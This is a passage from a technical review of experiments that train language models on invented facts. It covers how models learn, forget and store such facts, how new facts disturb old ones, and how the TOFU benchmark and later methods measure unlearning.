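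Unfamiliar statements can also affect a model that only reads them. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, gave 21 models a list of 100 statements and then asked whether a true statement was correct. Some lists used well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Others used made-up names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". In the test on cities, after a list from known fiction, the typical model stopped accepting 27% of the true statements it had previously accepted. The figure was just over half after a list of made-up names. The models read these lists in the prompt and were not trained on them, so the result does not show what injection would do. It does suggest that models can react to the unfamiliarity of a name itself, and that made-up names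 are not neutral material in an experiment.

The size of the effect depends on the design. In the FictionalQA experiment, where 95% of the training text came from the web, the models predicted ordinary web text about as well as before. Using facts about invented people does not rule out side effects, but an experimenter can check for them by testing the model on unrelated real facts.

Invented facts may also not be independent of each other. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* reports that many of FictionalQA's 7,500 questions are similarly worded questions about the same fact, so it groups them by event, fact and answer. Kirchenbauer and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, so their 3,036 questions test fewer than 3,036 separate facts. Documents repeat facts too, which makes the number of exposures uncertain.

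### The case against fake facts

Gekhman and colleagues considered using fake facts in their experiment but decided against it. They describe a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Barack Obama, place of birth, Honolulu). They object to both of the main ways to fake one.

If both the subject and the object are invented, the model learns about somebody it has no knowledge of. But a model learning a new fact usually knows the subject already and lacks one detail, as when it knows who Obama is but not where he was born. Experiments on invented people would therefore cover only a small part of what happens when a model learns something new.

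If the subject is real and only the object is invented, the new statement may contradict what the model has already learned. For example, a model trained to say that Obama was born in London has probably already learned that he was born in Honolulu. The experiment would then measure how a model updates a fact, not how it acquires one.

Gekhman and colleagues instead looked for real facts that the model did not know. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and for each set collected the most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. If none of the 170 answers was right, they classed the fact as unknown. Models fine-tuned on other facts answered at most 3.2% of the questions about these unknown facts correctly, so Gekhman and colleagues estimate that they misclassified no more than about 3% of them. That estimate may be too low, because a model can hold a fact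 and still fail to produce it, even after fine-tuning. The procedure also took more than 15 million model runs.

Liu and colleagues needed more certainty about what a model knows, because they wanted to teach it to write biographies using only that knowledge. They used two small sets of extra weights. One set learns the facts about a person, and the other learns to turn known facts into a biography. In one version of the training data, the model knows only the birth year of an invented person called Avery Linwood, and the correct biography mentions only the year. In another, it knows only her birthplace, and the correct biography mentions only that. The biography-writing weights must work with both versions, so they have to use whichever facts the model knows.

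This training works only if the experimenter can remove a fact completely. An invented fact is held only in the extra weights, so removing them removes the fact. A real fact might remain in the model from pretraining, and the training would then teach the model to withhold something it knew. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that only invented facts give definite control over what a model knows.

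They also found that a model could learn a general skill from invented people and apply it to real ones, but only when the training method kept the invented facts separate from the skill. They trained the skill weights entirely on invented people, then removed the fact weights and asked for biographies of real people. The model got 45.3% of its claims right, compared with 32.7% after ordinary fine-tuning on real biographies. Training on the same kind of fiction without separate fact weights gave the 15.4% mentioned above.

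The two positions are compatible. Liu and colleagues are right that an invented fact is the better choice when the experiment depends on the model not knowing that fact. Gekhman and colleagues question whether the model then learns the fact in a typical way, which remains uncertain even if the model definitely didn't know it beforehand. Most news is about people, places and companies that the model already knows, so a developer who wants to know what happens when a model learns this year's news should be cautious about results from wholly invented people.

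Testing directly whether models handle invented and real facts differently would require two equally difficult sets. *MemoReason* (2026), a test of reasoning about documents supplied in the prompt, criticizes earlier work for comparing a fictitious dataset with an unrelated factual one. In such a comparison, models might score lower on the fictitious dataset because its questions are harder, not because they lack prior knowledge of its facts. *MemoReason* fills the same templates with real and fictitious details, so the structure of the documents and the logic of the questions stay the same.

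### Datasets that leak into training data

An invented fact may not stay new. Maini and colleagues state that the invented authors in TOFU do not exist in the pretraining data of present-day models. They infer this from how they made the data. Outsiders can't confirm it by searching the training text of most large models, because the companies that train them don't publish it. Dies and colleagues had to use indirect signs, such as the probability that models gave to each word, to estimate how familiar their statements were.

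An invented fact could already be in a model's training data by coincidence. Jaime Vasquez, a fictional author in TOFU, probably shares his name with real people. Liu and colleagues discarded invented people whose names matched a Wikipedia entry. They also tried filtering names by how often they occurred in a public training corpus, with similar results. Such filters miss real people who appear only on obscure web pages.

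Publication is a larger risk. TOFU and FictionalQA can both be downloaded, and the papers about them print sample questions with the answers. Developers who collect web text for a new model could easily include this material, and the model would then have learned the facts before the experiment began. Kirchenbauer and colleagues discuss this kind of contamination for tests in general, where even a few leaked or reworded questions can raise scores, but they do not report a case involving invented facts.

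A leak would especially harm an unlearning experiment. The retain model is supposed to show how a model behaves without the forgotten facts. If the pretrained model was trained on TOFU, the retain model contains those facts too, and an unlearning method could match it without removing them. Testing the pretrained model first may reveal the problem, but a high score is hard to interpret because a newer model may just be better at guessing.

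Generating a new dataset can get around this problem. Kirchenbauer and colleagues call their pipeline a "living asset" because anyone can run it again to produce new events, documents and questions. Comparing a model's scores on the old and new sets also tests for leaks. A model that has read the old set should score higher on it, while one that is only guessing should score about the same on both.

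That comparison works only if the new set is made the same way as the old one, which is difficult when a language model writes it. Companies replace their models, and a different model will write different stories, with questions that may be easier or harder. If the same model writes both sets, it may repeat itself, as GPT-4 did with its August birthdays and its books about whispers. A leaked set could then help a model guess the answers in the new one. Template biographies avoid both problems, but their prose is less natural. A new set also makes it harder to compare new results with published ones, unless researchers rerun the older methods on it.

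## What have invented facts shown about how models learn and forget?

Researchers know exactly when a model reads an injected fact, so they can test the model just before and just after. Chang and colleagues based their study on this comparison.

### What one exposure adds and how fast it fades

The study used versions of OLMo with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. For each test sentence, Chang and colleagues recorded the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the missing ending. This number is 0 for a certain ending, about −2.3 for one with a probability of 10%, and lower for less likely ones. The effect of a training batch spreads over several later updates, so the probability peaks a little after the model reads the passage. They took the highest value within 50 steps as the peak and defined two measures:

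gain from an exposure = (value at the peak) − (value just before the exposure)

retention after t steps = (value t steps after the last peak − value before the first exposure) ÷ (value at the last peak − value before the first exposure)

Suppose that ten exposures raise the value from −8 to −5, and that further training lowers it to −7. The model has kept one of the three points it gained, so retention is one third. Even at the peak, the ending has a probability of only 0.7%, so the model would hardly ever write it. The researchers didn't test what the models write, and some of the changes they measured may be too small to produce a right answer.

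The probability jumped after every exposure and then declined. The jump was largest for sentences copied from the passage, smaller for paraphrases, and smallest for sentences that combined several of its facts. The decline followed a simple rule:

retention lost between steps t₁ and t₂ ≈ a × log(t₂ ÷ t₁)

The model therefore loses the same share of the gain whenever the time since the peak doubles, and most of the loss comes early. The constant a measures how fast the model forgets.

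Repeating one passage ten times produced higher peak gains than showing ten paraphrases, even on the paraphrased test sentences. But the models lost the gains from repetition faster, and by step 2,000 the two conditions had reached a similar level. In the 7-billion-parameter model saved after 500 billion tokens, the forgetting rate a for test sentences copied from the passage was 0.25 with repetition and 0.21 with paraphrases. For sentences that combined facts, it was 0.20 and 0.15. The advantage of paraphrases was less consistent in the version saved after 1.5 trillion tokens. There, a was 0.21 in both conditions for paraphrased test sentences, and for sentences that combined facts it was lower with repetition (0.16) than with paraphrases (0.19).

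The larger model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one, but the copy saved after 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining gained no more per exposure than the one saved after 170 billion. Chang and colleagues suggest that extra data helps mainly by presenting more facts often enough to learn, rather than by making the model learn faster. When they used batches of 128 sequences instead of 2,048, each exposure added more, but the amount of further training text that would erase the whole gain shrank by a factor of dozens.

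They propose a "learnability threshold" based on these curves. If a fact appears so rarely in training that each gain fades completely before the next exposure, the gains never add up, however long training lasts. This would explain why models do badly on rare real facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that recall of real facts depends on how often they occur in the training data (cited in *Facts in Stats*, 2025). That result is consistent with a threshold but doesn't test it, because their counts didn't show how far apart the exposures were.

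### Memorizing a text without learning the fact

*Physics of Language Models*, the 2023 study in which varied biographies raised accuracy from 9.7% to 96.6%, also investigated why one biography per person was not enough. The models had memorized the text. Within a biography, they predicted the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99% of the time. A larger model with 682 million parameters still failed on questions after 1,350 exposures to each person.

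To find where the model linked people to their employers, Allen-Zhu and Li examined the long list of numbers it computes at each token as it reads. They trained a simple classifier to predict a person's employer from these numbers. The biographies always gave the birth date first, then the birth city, university, major and employer. The classifier was right about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer, where it was almost always right. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the preceding details, roughly as "the person who was born on October 2, 1996, and studied communications at MIT works at Meta Platforms". A question that mentions only Anya Briar Forger's name supplies none of those details. The models did better on birth dates, answering 33% of the questions, which supports this explanation because the birth date came directly after the name in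 every biography.

Varying the text fixes the problem because the model can no longer rely on the other details as cues. Giving each person five biographies with different wording but the same sentence order raised accuracy to 41%. Keeping the wording the same but shuffling the sentences into five random orders raised it to 70%, and varying both gave the 96.6%. The classifier could then read nearly every attribute from the name alone. A single fixed format may also be one reason the fact sheets in FictionalQA had so little effect.

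Two further results suggest that rare facts in ordinary training data may be easier for a model to use than facts from a single invented biography. When Allen-Zhu and Li added questions about half of the people to the pretraining data, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography. Writing varied biographies for some people also improved the model's answers about people who had only one. Ordinary training data contains many questions, as well as descriptions of celebrities by many different writers.

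The experiment needed invented people because a model that correctly gives Abraham Lincoln's birthplace may have seen that question in training. Allen-Zhu and Li report that other researchers confirmed the results with a pretrained Llama model of 7 billion parameters. The nearest evidence on real facts comes from *It's All Training* (2026), in which the company PleIAs turned real source passages into synthetic training text. Its models reached high factual precision with 10 to 140 times fewer training tokens than similar models. But PleIAs changed much more than the wording, so the result can't show how much the varied wording contributed.

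### How many facts fit in a model?

With invented people, researchers can also calculate how much information there is to learn. A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit of information, and an attribute with n equally likely values carries log₂ n bits. The 2024 paper in the *Physics of Language Models* series uses this formula to count the bits in each biography.

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
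|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Birth date | 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| City of work | Follows from the employer | 0 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The model must also learn which people exist. There are 400 × 400 × 1,000 = 160 million possible names, and for a population of N people each name costs about log₂(160,000,000 ÷ N) bits. The division by N reflects that the order of the people carries no information. For a population of 1,000, this gives

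log₂(160,000) = 17.29 bits per name

1,000 × (17.29 + 47.59) = 64,880 bits

or about 8 kilobytes. With 10 million people, a name costs only 4 bits, because so many of the possible names are in use, and the whole population comes to about 516 million bits.

Models often learn part of a fact, and the measure counts that part by subtracting the remaining uncertainty from the initial uncertainty. If a model has narrowed an employer from 263 companies to two equally likely ones, it has learned 8.04 − 1 = 7.04 bits.

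Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of 10,000 to 10 million invented people. After 1,000 exposures to each person, the best models of every size stored between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a model would need about 258 million parameters to store the facts about 10 million people. The shape of the network made little difference at 1,000 exposures, and biographies written by a Llama model gave nearly the same result as biographies written from templates.

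When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, the model's capacity for facts it had seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Starting every useful text with a special token, much as a web page carries the name of its site, reduced the loss to a factor of two. The 2-bit figure therefore applies to long training on clean data, not to a typical model trained on web text.

Measured capacity also depends on what the experimenter counts. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on uniformly random data, which has no patterns to learn, so every correct prediction must come from memory. They estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cautions that some capacity estimates hold for a specific dataset size and don't show how capacity changes with the amount of data.

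Lu and colleagues (2024), whose work *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes, partly checked the result on real facts by training models on Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database. As with invented facts, the number of facts learned grew in proportion to model size. But they estimated that memorizing all of Wikidata in 100 passes would take about 1,000 billion parameters, while Allen-Zhu and Li had estimated that 7 billion could hold everything in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks. The two estimates concern different collections of facts, and Lu and colleagues' models were still improving after 100 passes. The proportional growth seems to carry over to real facts, but there is no agreed rate for them. Real attributes are not equally likely or independent, so nobody knows how many bits a real fact contains, which makes a rate in bits hard to establish.

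Researchers already use these capacity results to measure models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* uses factual capacity to estimate the size of models whose developers don't disclose it. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) uses the invented biographies to measure the capacity of a new model design.

### The plateau before learning

Capacity describes a model at the end of training. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues tracked a model of 44 million parameters from the start of its training on biographies of the same kind. They tested it on sentence patterns that had never been used for the person in question during training, so verbatim memorization could not explain its correct answers. They could also calculate the best score a model could get from how common each birthplace or employer is, without any information about individuals.

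The model learned in three stages. It first learned what kinds of values occur and how often, which very quickly brought it to this no-knowledge score. Its score then stayed at that plateau for a long time before the model began to connect particular people with their attributes. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people, so a model trained on a large population could spend much of its training without learning any individual's facts.

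The model was changing during the plateau even though its score stayed flat. Language models use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier words when they predict the next one, and predicting James Frida Zhu's birthplace requires attention to his name. To test whether learning where to attend caused the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model but replaced its attention patterns with those of a model that had passed the plateau. The new model had no plateau. Attention patterns taken from earlier in the first model's plateau helped less.

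The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared more often than others, probably because a model can build this pathway on a few frequent people and then use it for everyone. But uneven frequencies slow the last stage, since the less common people rarely appear in training. Training on a small group first and then on everyone equally avoided this trade-off and left the model with more knowledge.

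These results come from a small model trained only on biographies, and Zucchet and colleagues did not repeat the experiments with real facts. They speculate that similar plateaus occur in training on natural text. Many skills develop at once in such training, and nobody can calculate the score of a model that knows everything except the individual facts.

### Recognizing a fact before being able to state it

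Whether a model has learned a fact also depends on the form of the question. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, compared how well models produce an invented fact with how well they recognize it as correct. They invented 150 facts, for example that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and wrote ten differently worded training sentences for each. They fine-tuned eight Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on these sentences but never on questions.

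Each model then had to name the cure, confirm the right cure and reject a wrong one. The recognition score averages the last two, so a model that always answers "yes" gets 50%. In every family, recognition improved before naming did, and for a time a model could reliably confirm a cure that it could hardly ever name. This gap usually closed with more training, although the smallest Phi model still had one at the end. The training loss, the standard measure of prediction error, fell steadily throughout and did not reflect the gap.

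When Davidson and colleagues continued training the models on unrelated real facts, the models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and levelled off. In another experiment, they replaced the answer in all the training sentences with a new one, but nothing in the new sentences ruled out the old answer. The models switched to producing the new answer but confirmed both answers as correct.

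Davidson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models, using real stock index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, confirmed it 80% of the time and rejected a wrong score 88% of the time. The gap tended to be smaller for recent and widely reported events, and the models never fully learned the lottery numbers. This matches the order found with invented facts. However, how often the models saw each fact in training is unknown, so the researchers had to assume that stock prices appear more often in the training data than lottery numbers.

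The evidence that models keep old answers after an update is weaker. When the models were asked which song held a certain position in the US charts in a given week, they were worse at rejecting the song that had held it a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. They may have retained both answers, or the song from the neighbouring week may be a more plausible mistake.

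### What new facts do to old ones

In the study by Zucchet and colleagues, fine-tuning on new people quickly damaged what the model knew about the original ones. Most of the loss came in the first few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new people, and the loss was larger when there were more of them. Mixing in the old biographies helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial drop. Further training on some of the original people did not cause this damage. The attention patterns stayed stable, so the researchers attribute the loss to the layers that appear to store the associations.

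Gekhman and colleagues had seen a similar decline with real facts, but the cause was unclear. The model might be running out of capacity to store facts, fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts might teach it to answer without knowing, or new facts might disrupt old ones about similar things. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by changing only the names of invented places.

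Researchers taught a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters which country each of many invented places was in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. After it learned a million places with realistic names, its accuracy on real facts it had known before was 39 percentage points below its peak. After a million places with codes, the loss was at most 4 points. If the model had forgotten because it ran out of capacity or picked up a habit of guessing, both kinds of names should have done similar damage.

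Kaplan and colleagues then made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens in each name-like name with pieces of code. Before training, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of each kind were to its representations of real cities, on a scale where 1 means two representations point in the same direction. They then taught the model 10,000 places with each kind of name.

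| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Loss on real facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A simple model of memory predicts this order. If each place has an internal representation k, and one set of weights links all the places to their countries, then learning a new place changes the score of each answer for an old one by roughly

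change = (strength of the push toward the new answer) × (overlap between k for the new place and k for the old place)

Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also shifts its answer for Milan slightly toward Greece. Training on the random code produces an equally strong push, but the code overlaps little with Milan, so the answer for Milan shifts less.

The damage also occurs with real facts. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 8,000 real facts that it knew and 8,000 that it didn't. Its accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points, but stayed stable when they left out the unknown facts. Self-distillation, which penalizes the model for departing from the predictions of an early copy of itself, reduced the drop to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. The evidence that overlap explains the damage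 comes mainly from the invented places, because no one can replace Milan's name with a random code and leave everything else about it unchanged.

The names used in invented facts affect how much learning those facts damages a model's other knowledge. Facts about random codes are convenient because they leave that knowledge almost untouched, but experiments that use them will therefore understate the damage from teaching a model about new people and places with ordinary names.

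### Absurd facts last longer than ordinary ones

The content of a fact also affects how long a model retains it. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (Sun, Miller and colleagues, 2024) introduces Outlandish, a dataset of five short texts that contradict common knowledge. In one, mammals come from Uranus and reached Earth 79 million years ago on the "space toilet" that killed the dinosaurs. Each text contains four to six keywords (in this one, "Uranus", "79", "toilet", "epistemic" and "colonists") and comes in 200 wordings.

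Each absurd text has two matched versions with the same keywords. The mundane version uses them in sentences meant to agree with common knowledge, for example that mammals come from Earth and arose more than 79 million years ago. The jumbled version keeps the opening of the absurd text but scrambles the words that follow. If the absurd text lasted longer only because of its unusual words, the other two versions should last as long.

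Sun and colleagues injected the texts while fine-tuning PaLM, a Google model, on unrelated instructions. They usually used the version with 8 billion parameters. They then tested whether the model could still predict the keywords from the words before them. It retained the absurd texts for more than 10,000 training steps after the last exposure and forgot both matched versions much sooner. Ten exposures were enough for it to keep some of the keywords that long. Models with 128 million to 24 billion parameters also retained absurd texts, as did a Gemma model with 2 billion.

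This is less durable than the number of steps makes it sound. Most runs used batches of two examples, so 10,000 steps cover 20,000 examples, about as many as OLMo processes in ten steps of normal pretraining. Five texts are also a small sample, and the mundane and absurd versions are imperfectly matched. Their openings differ, and some of the mundane versions are odd themselves, such as one that calls Earth "epistemically smaller than Uranus". Sun and colleagues did not compare real facts with invented ones, so how long a model retains a surprising but true fact remains untested.

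The absurd texts also affected unrelated answers. After training on the claim that mammals arrived 79 million years ago, the model answered 79 when asked how fast mammals run and how far they travel. The mundane and jumbled versions had much less of this effect. A test that only checks whether "79" appears in an answer could count these errors as knowledge of the fact. Keeping only the largest 15% of the weight changes from every 500 training steps almost erased the model's memory of the absurd text and barely harmed its performance on the main task.

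Experimenters therefore need to choose test facts that resemble the knowledge they want to study. Absurd facts make learning easy to detect because a model would almost never produce them by chance, but results from them may overstate how long ordinary facts last and how far they spread. Absurd facts are also better suited to studying deliberately planted falsehoods than to studying how models retain news. In an experiment meant to cover both, testing matched plausible and implausible versions of each fact would show whether plausibility affects the result.

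## How do invented facts test unlearning?

Researchers judge an unlearning method by comparing its result with a retain model, which never trained on the data that the method removes. They can rarely get a retain model when the knowledge is real. When Maini and colleagues designed TOFU, they had in mind a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and wants a chatbot to forget that article. To build the retain model, the chatbot's developer would have to search the training data for anything else about the person, then repeat all of pretraining without the article.

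TOFU avoids repeating pretraining because its invented authors enter the model only in fine-tuning. Researchers fine-tune one copy of a pretrained model on all 200 authors. They fine-tune a second copy, the retain model, with the same settings but without the authors that the first copy will have to forget. Training the retain model takes five passes over fewer than 4,000 short questions and answers. *KUDA* (2026), which presents a newer unlearning method, still gets its comparison model this way.

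Comparison with a single retain model is a modest standard, because it doesn't show how much results vary from one training run to the next. To capture that variation, the organizers of a 2023 competition on unlearning proposed comparing the outputs of more than 500 copies of a model. Maini and colleagues thought this would take too much computation for language models, so they designed a test that needs only one unlearned model and one retain model.

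### The task and its questions

TOFU has three forget sets, which contain 2, 10 and 20 of the 200 authors. Each author has 20 questions, so the sets contain 40, 200 and 400 questions, or 1%, 5% and 10% of the data. The model has to forget everything about these authors, not just single facts. An unlearning method may train on the forget set and on samples from the retain set, but the computation it uses may grow only in proportion to the number of questions it removes. Otherwise, one person's request would take too much computation for a developer to honour.

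After unlearning, researchers test the model on four groups of questions: the forget set, the retain set (about the other invented authors), questions about real authors, and questions about general world facts. The last three are progressively less like the forgotten material, so they show how far the damage from unlearning spreads.

Maini and colleagues score each answer in three ways. One is ROUGE-L recall, the word-overlap measure that gave untrained models such high scores. Another is the probability of the right answer, adjusted for its length:

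score of an answer = (probability of the whole answer)^(1 ÷ number of tokens)

Without this adjustment, long answers would look unlikely just because they contain more tokens. For questions about real authors and world facts, the score is instead the right answer's probability divided by the total probability of all the options.

The third measure is the truth ratio:

truth ratio = (average score of the wrong answers) ÷ (score of the paraphrased right answer)

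Each question has five wrong answers. The ratio uses the paraphrase because an unlearning method could make the exact training sentence less probable without removing the fact from the model.

Take the question about Carmen Montenegro's genre, with made-up numbers. Suppose the paraphrase, "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", has ten tokens and a total probability of 0.001. Its score is 0.001^(1/10) ≈ 0.50. If the wrong answers score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, their average is 0.30, and the truth ratio is

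0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60

A value below 1 means that the model favours the right answer. The preference is stronger than 0.60 suggests, because the scores are per token. Over ten tokens, the right answer is (0.50 ÷ 0.30)¹⁰, or about 165, times as probable as a wrong answer with a score of 0.30. If unlearning lowers the right answer's score to 0.30 and leaves the others unchanged, the truth ratio rises to 1. The target is the retain model's ratio rather than 1, because some right answers are easier to guess than the wrong ones GPT-4 wrote.

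The scores on the three groups outside the forget set make up a number called model utility. For these groups, Maini and colleagues replace the truth ratio with 1 minus the truth ratio, or zero if that is negative, so that higher is better. Three measures on three groups give nine scores, which they combine with a harmonic mean:

model utility = 9 ÷ (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/s₉)

One very low score pulls the harmonic mean down much more than the ordinary mean. If eight scores are 0.90 and one is 0.05, the ordinary mean is 0.81 but the harmonic mean is 0.31.

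### Forget quality

To measure forgetting, Maini and colleagues compute a truth ratio for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the retain model. They then compare the two collections of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check of whether two samples could come from the same distribution. For every value x, the test compares the share of each model's ratios that lie at or below x. The largest difference between the two shares, D, determines the p-value. When both models answer the same n questions, the formula for the p-value reduces to

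p ≈ 2 × e^(−n × D²)

This p-value is the forget quality. Suppose that 30% of the unlearned model's ratios are at most 0.8, compared with 10% of the retain model's, and that no other cutoff gives a larger difference. Then D is 0.20, and the p-value depends heavily on the size of the forget set.

| Authors to forget | Questions | p when D = 0.20 | Largest D with p of at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
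| 2 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.0007 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.0000002 | 0.10 |

The same mismatch passes easily on the smallest set and fails badly on the other two, so forget quality on one set is weak evidence of forget quality on another.

In this test, a p-value above the threshold, typically 0.05, counts as success. Scientists usually hope for a low p-value because it is evidence of a difference, but here a difference means that unlearning failed. Either the unlearned model still favours the right answers more than the retain model does, or unlearning went too far and the model now avoids them.

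A high p-value only means that the test found no difference, and with 40 questions it can miss a large one. The test also compares the overall spread of the ratios and ignores which question each one belongs to. A model could remember one author perfectly and be unusually wrong about another, and the spread might still look right. Maini and colleagues add that a model reduced to gibberish may score well because it gives right and wrong answers similar probabilities. They rely on model utility to identify such models. Not every broken model passes, however. A model with random weights failed their test with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁹ on the largest set.

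A model can also fail the test without knowing anything about the invented authors. At the 0.05 threshold, the original pretrained Llama-2-7B passes only for the smallest set of forgotten authors, although Maini and colleagues describe it as indistinguishable from their retain models. Its p-values were 0.165 for 2 authors, 0.030 for 10 and 0.003 for 20. This may be because the retain models had learned what TOFU answers look like from at least 180 other invented authors. To pass on the larger sets, a model must forget the authors in the set but keep what it learned from the rest.

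Small differences between high scores mean little. When Maini and colleagues compared retain models with each other on authors none had seen, the p-values ranged from 0.77 to 0.99.

### The first results

Maini and colleagues tried four simple methods on Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse, adjusting the weights to make the forget set's answers less likely. Gradient difference does the same but also continues ordinary training on retained questions, so it minimizes

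(prediction error on the retain set) − (prediction error on the forget set)

KL minimization replaces the first term with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on retained questions. Preference optimization trains the model to answer questions about the forgotten authors with one of 100 versions of "I don't know", while continuing to train it on the retained questions.

None of the unlearning methods worked. On the smallest set, utility hardly changed, but forget quality never rose above 0.01 for Llama or 0.001 for Phi, and doubling the number of passes did not bring Phi above 0.05. On the larger sets, some models reached a high forget quality but became useless. When asked what was next in Raven Marais's literary career, one unlearned Llama model generated "With a successful Marais Marauders series behind running running running..."

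The damage followed the order the four groups of questions were designed to detect. Using gradient difference to make Llama forget ten authors sharply worsened its answers about the other invented authors, worsened its answers about real authors less, and barely changed its answers about world facts. This was early evidence of entanglement, and a test on world facts alone would have missed most of the harm.

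### How later methods score

Even the simple methods have since produced better results than these. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 existing methods and variants with a new one, called ULD, on a Llama-2 chat model. The table gives forget quality followed by model utility.

| Method | 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.001 / 0.62 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ / 0.62 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ / 0.62 |
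| Gradient ascent | 0.40 / 0.52 | 0.05 / 0.37 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ / 0 |
| NPO with retain training | 0.58 / 0.57 | 0.46 / 0.44 | 0.29 / 0.53 |
| ULD | 0.99 / 0.62 | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.48 / 0.62 |

Negative preference optimization (NPO) trains a model to treat its original answers about the forgotten authors as bad, without giving it replacements. In this version, it passes on all three sets, but the model loses some utility. Gradient ascent passes easily on the smallest set, where Maini and colleagues had found no score above 0.01. One reason may be that Ji and colleagues trained for ten passes and reported whichever pass had the highest forget quality. A developer without a retain model could not choose when to stop this way. Ji and colleagues also found that some scores were sensitive to the random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of a training run.

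ULD looks like a solution to TOFU, but it never changes the original model. Ji and colleagues train a small assistant model to remember the forgotten authors and to have no preference among words on everything else. When the original model predicts a token, they subtract the assistant's scores:

final score = original model's score − α × assistant's score

The number α sets the strength of the subtraction. When the original model gives a high score to the right answer about a forgotten author, the assistant does too, and the two scores cancel. On other topics the assistant's scores are flat, so the subtraction changes nothing. The method therefore passes a test of forgetting even though the facts remain intact in the original model's weights and are now stored in the assistant's as well. That may be acceptable for a company that only lets users send questions to the combined system, but the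 method would be useless to one that publishes its weights.

ULD's results also show a weakness in the utility score. With 20 authors to forget, its utility stayed at 0.62 even though its word overlap with the right answers about retained authors fell from 98.2% to 85.9%. Its forget quality depended on training the assistant with paraphrases of the forget set, and fell to 10⁻⁷ without any of the extra paraphrased and false answers.

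The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes similar progress. Older methods consistently score below 0.1 on forget quality, while newer ones do better, with different trade-offs. The differences between methods grow as the forget set gets larger.

Because such different things can produce a good p-value, researchers increasingly use other scores. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), including three of TOFU's creators, tested the scores themselves. They trained 30 models on the facts about 20 TOFU authors, presented as biographies, questions or paraphrases, and another 30 on similar material without those facts. A good score should separate the two groups. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the truth ratio did best, at 0.95, while plain word overlap reached only 0.79.

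They then took about 400 models that had gone through unlearning, kept those that were still useful and seemed to have forgotten, and trained them briefly on the forgotten facts. A model that had really lost the facts should regain them no faster than the retain model:

robustness to relearning = (retain model's gain) ÷ (unlearned model's gain), with a maximum of 1

The truth ratio scored poorly here, at 0.43. Many models that had passed it relearned the facts suspiciously quickly. Extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer a model must be given before it completes the rest exactly, scored best overall.

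Dorna and colleagues used the better scores to compare eight unlearning methods on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. They combined a forgetting score, a utility score and a privacy score, again with a harmonic mean. The privacy score depends on membership inference, guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. The score is high if such guesses work no better or worse than they do on the retain model. The table shows some of the results.

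| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO, and RMU disrupts the model's internal representations of the forgotten material. By this measure, TOFU still shows clear differences between methods. The best method scores close to the retain model overall but well below it on privacy. Gradient difference has by far the highest forgetting score and the lowest privacy score, because it suppresses the answers so heavily that the model no longer behaves like one that was never trained on them.

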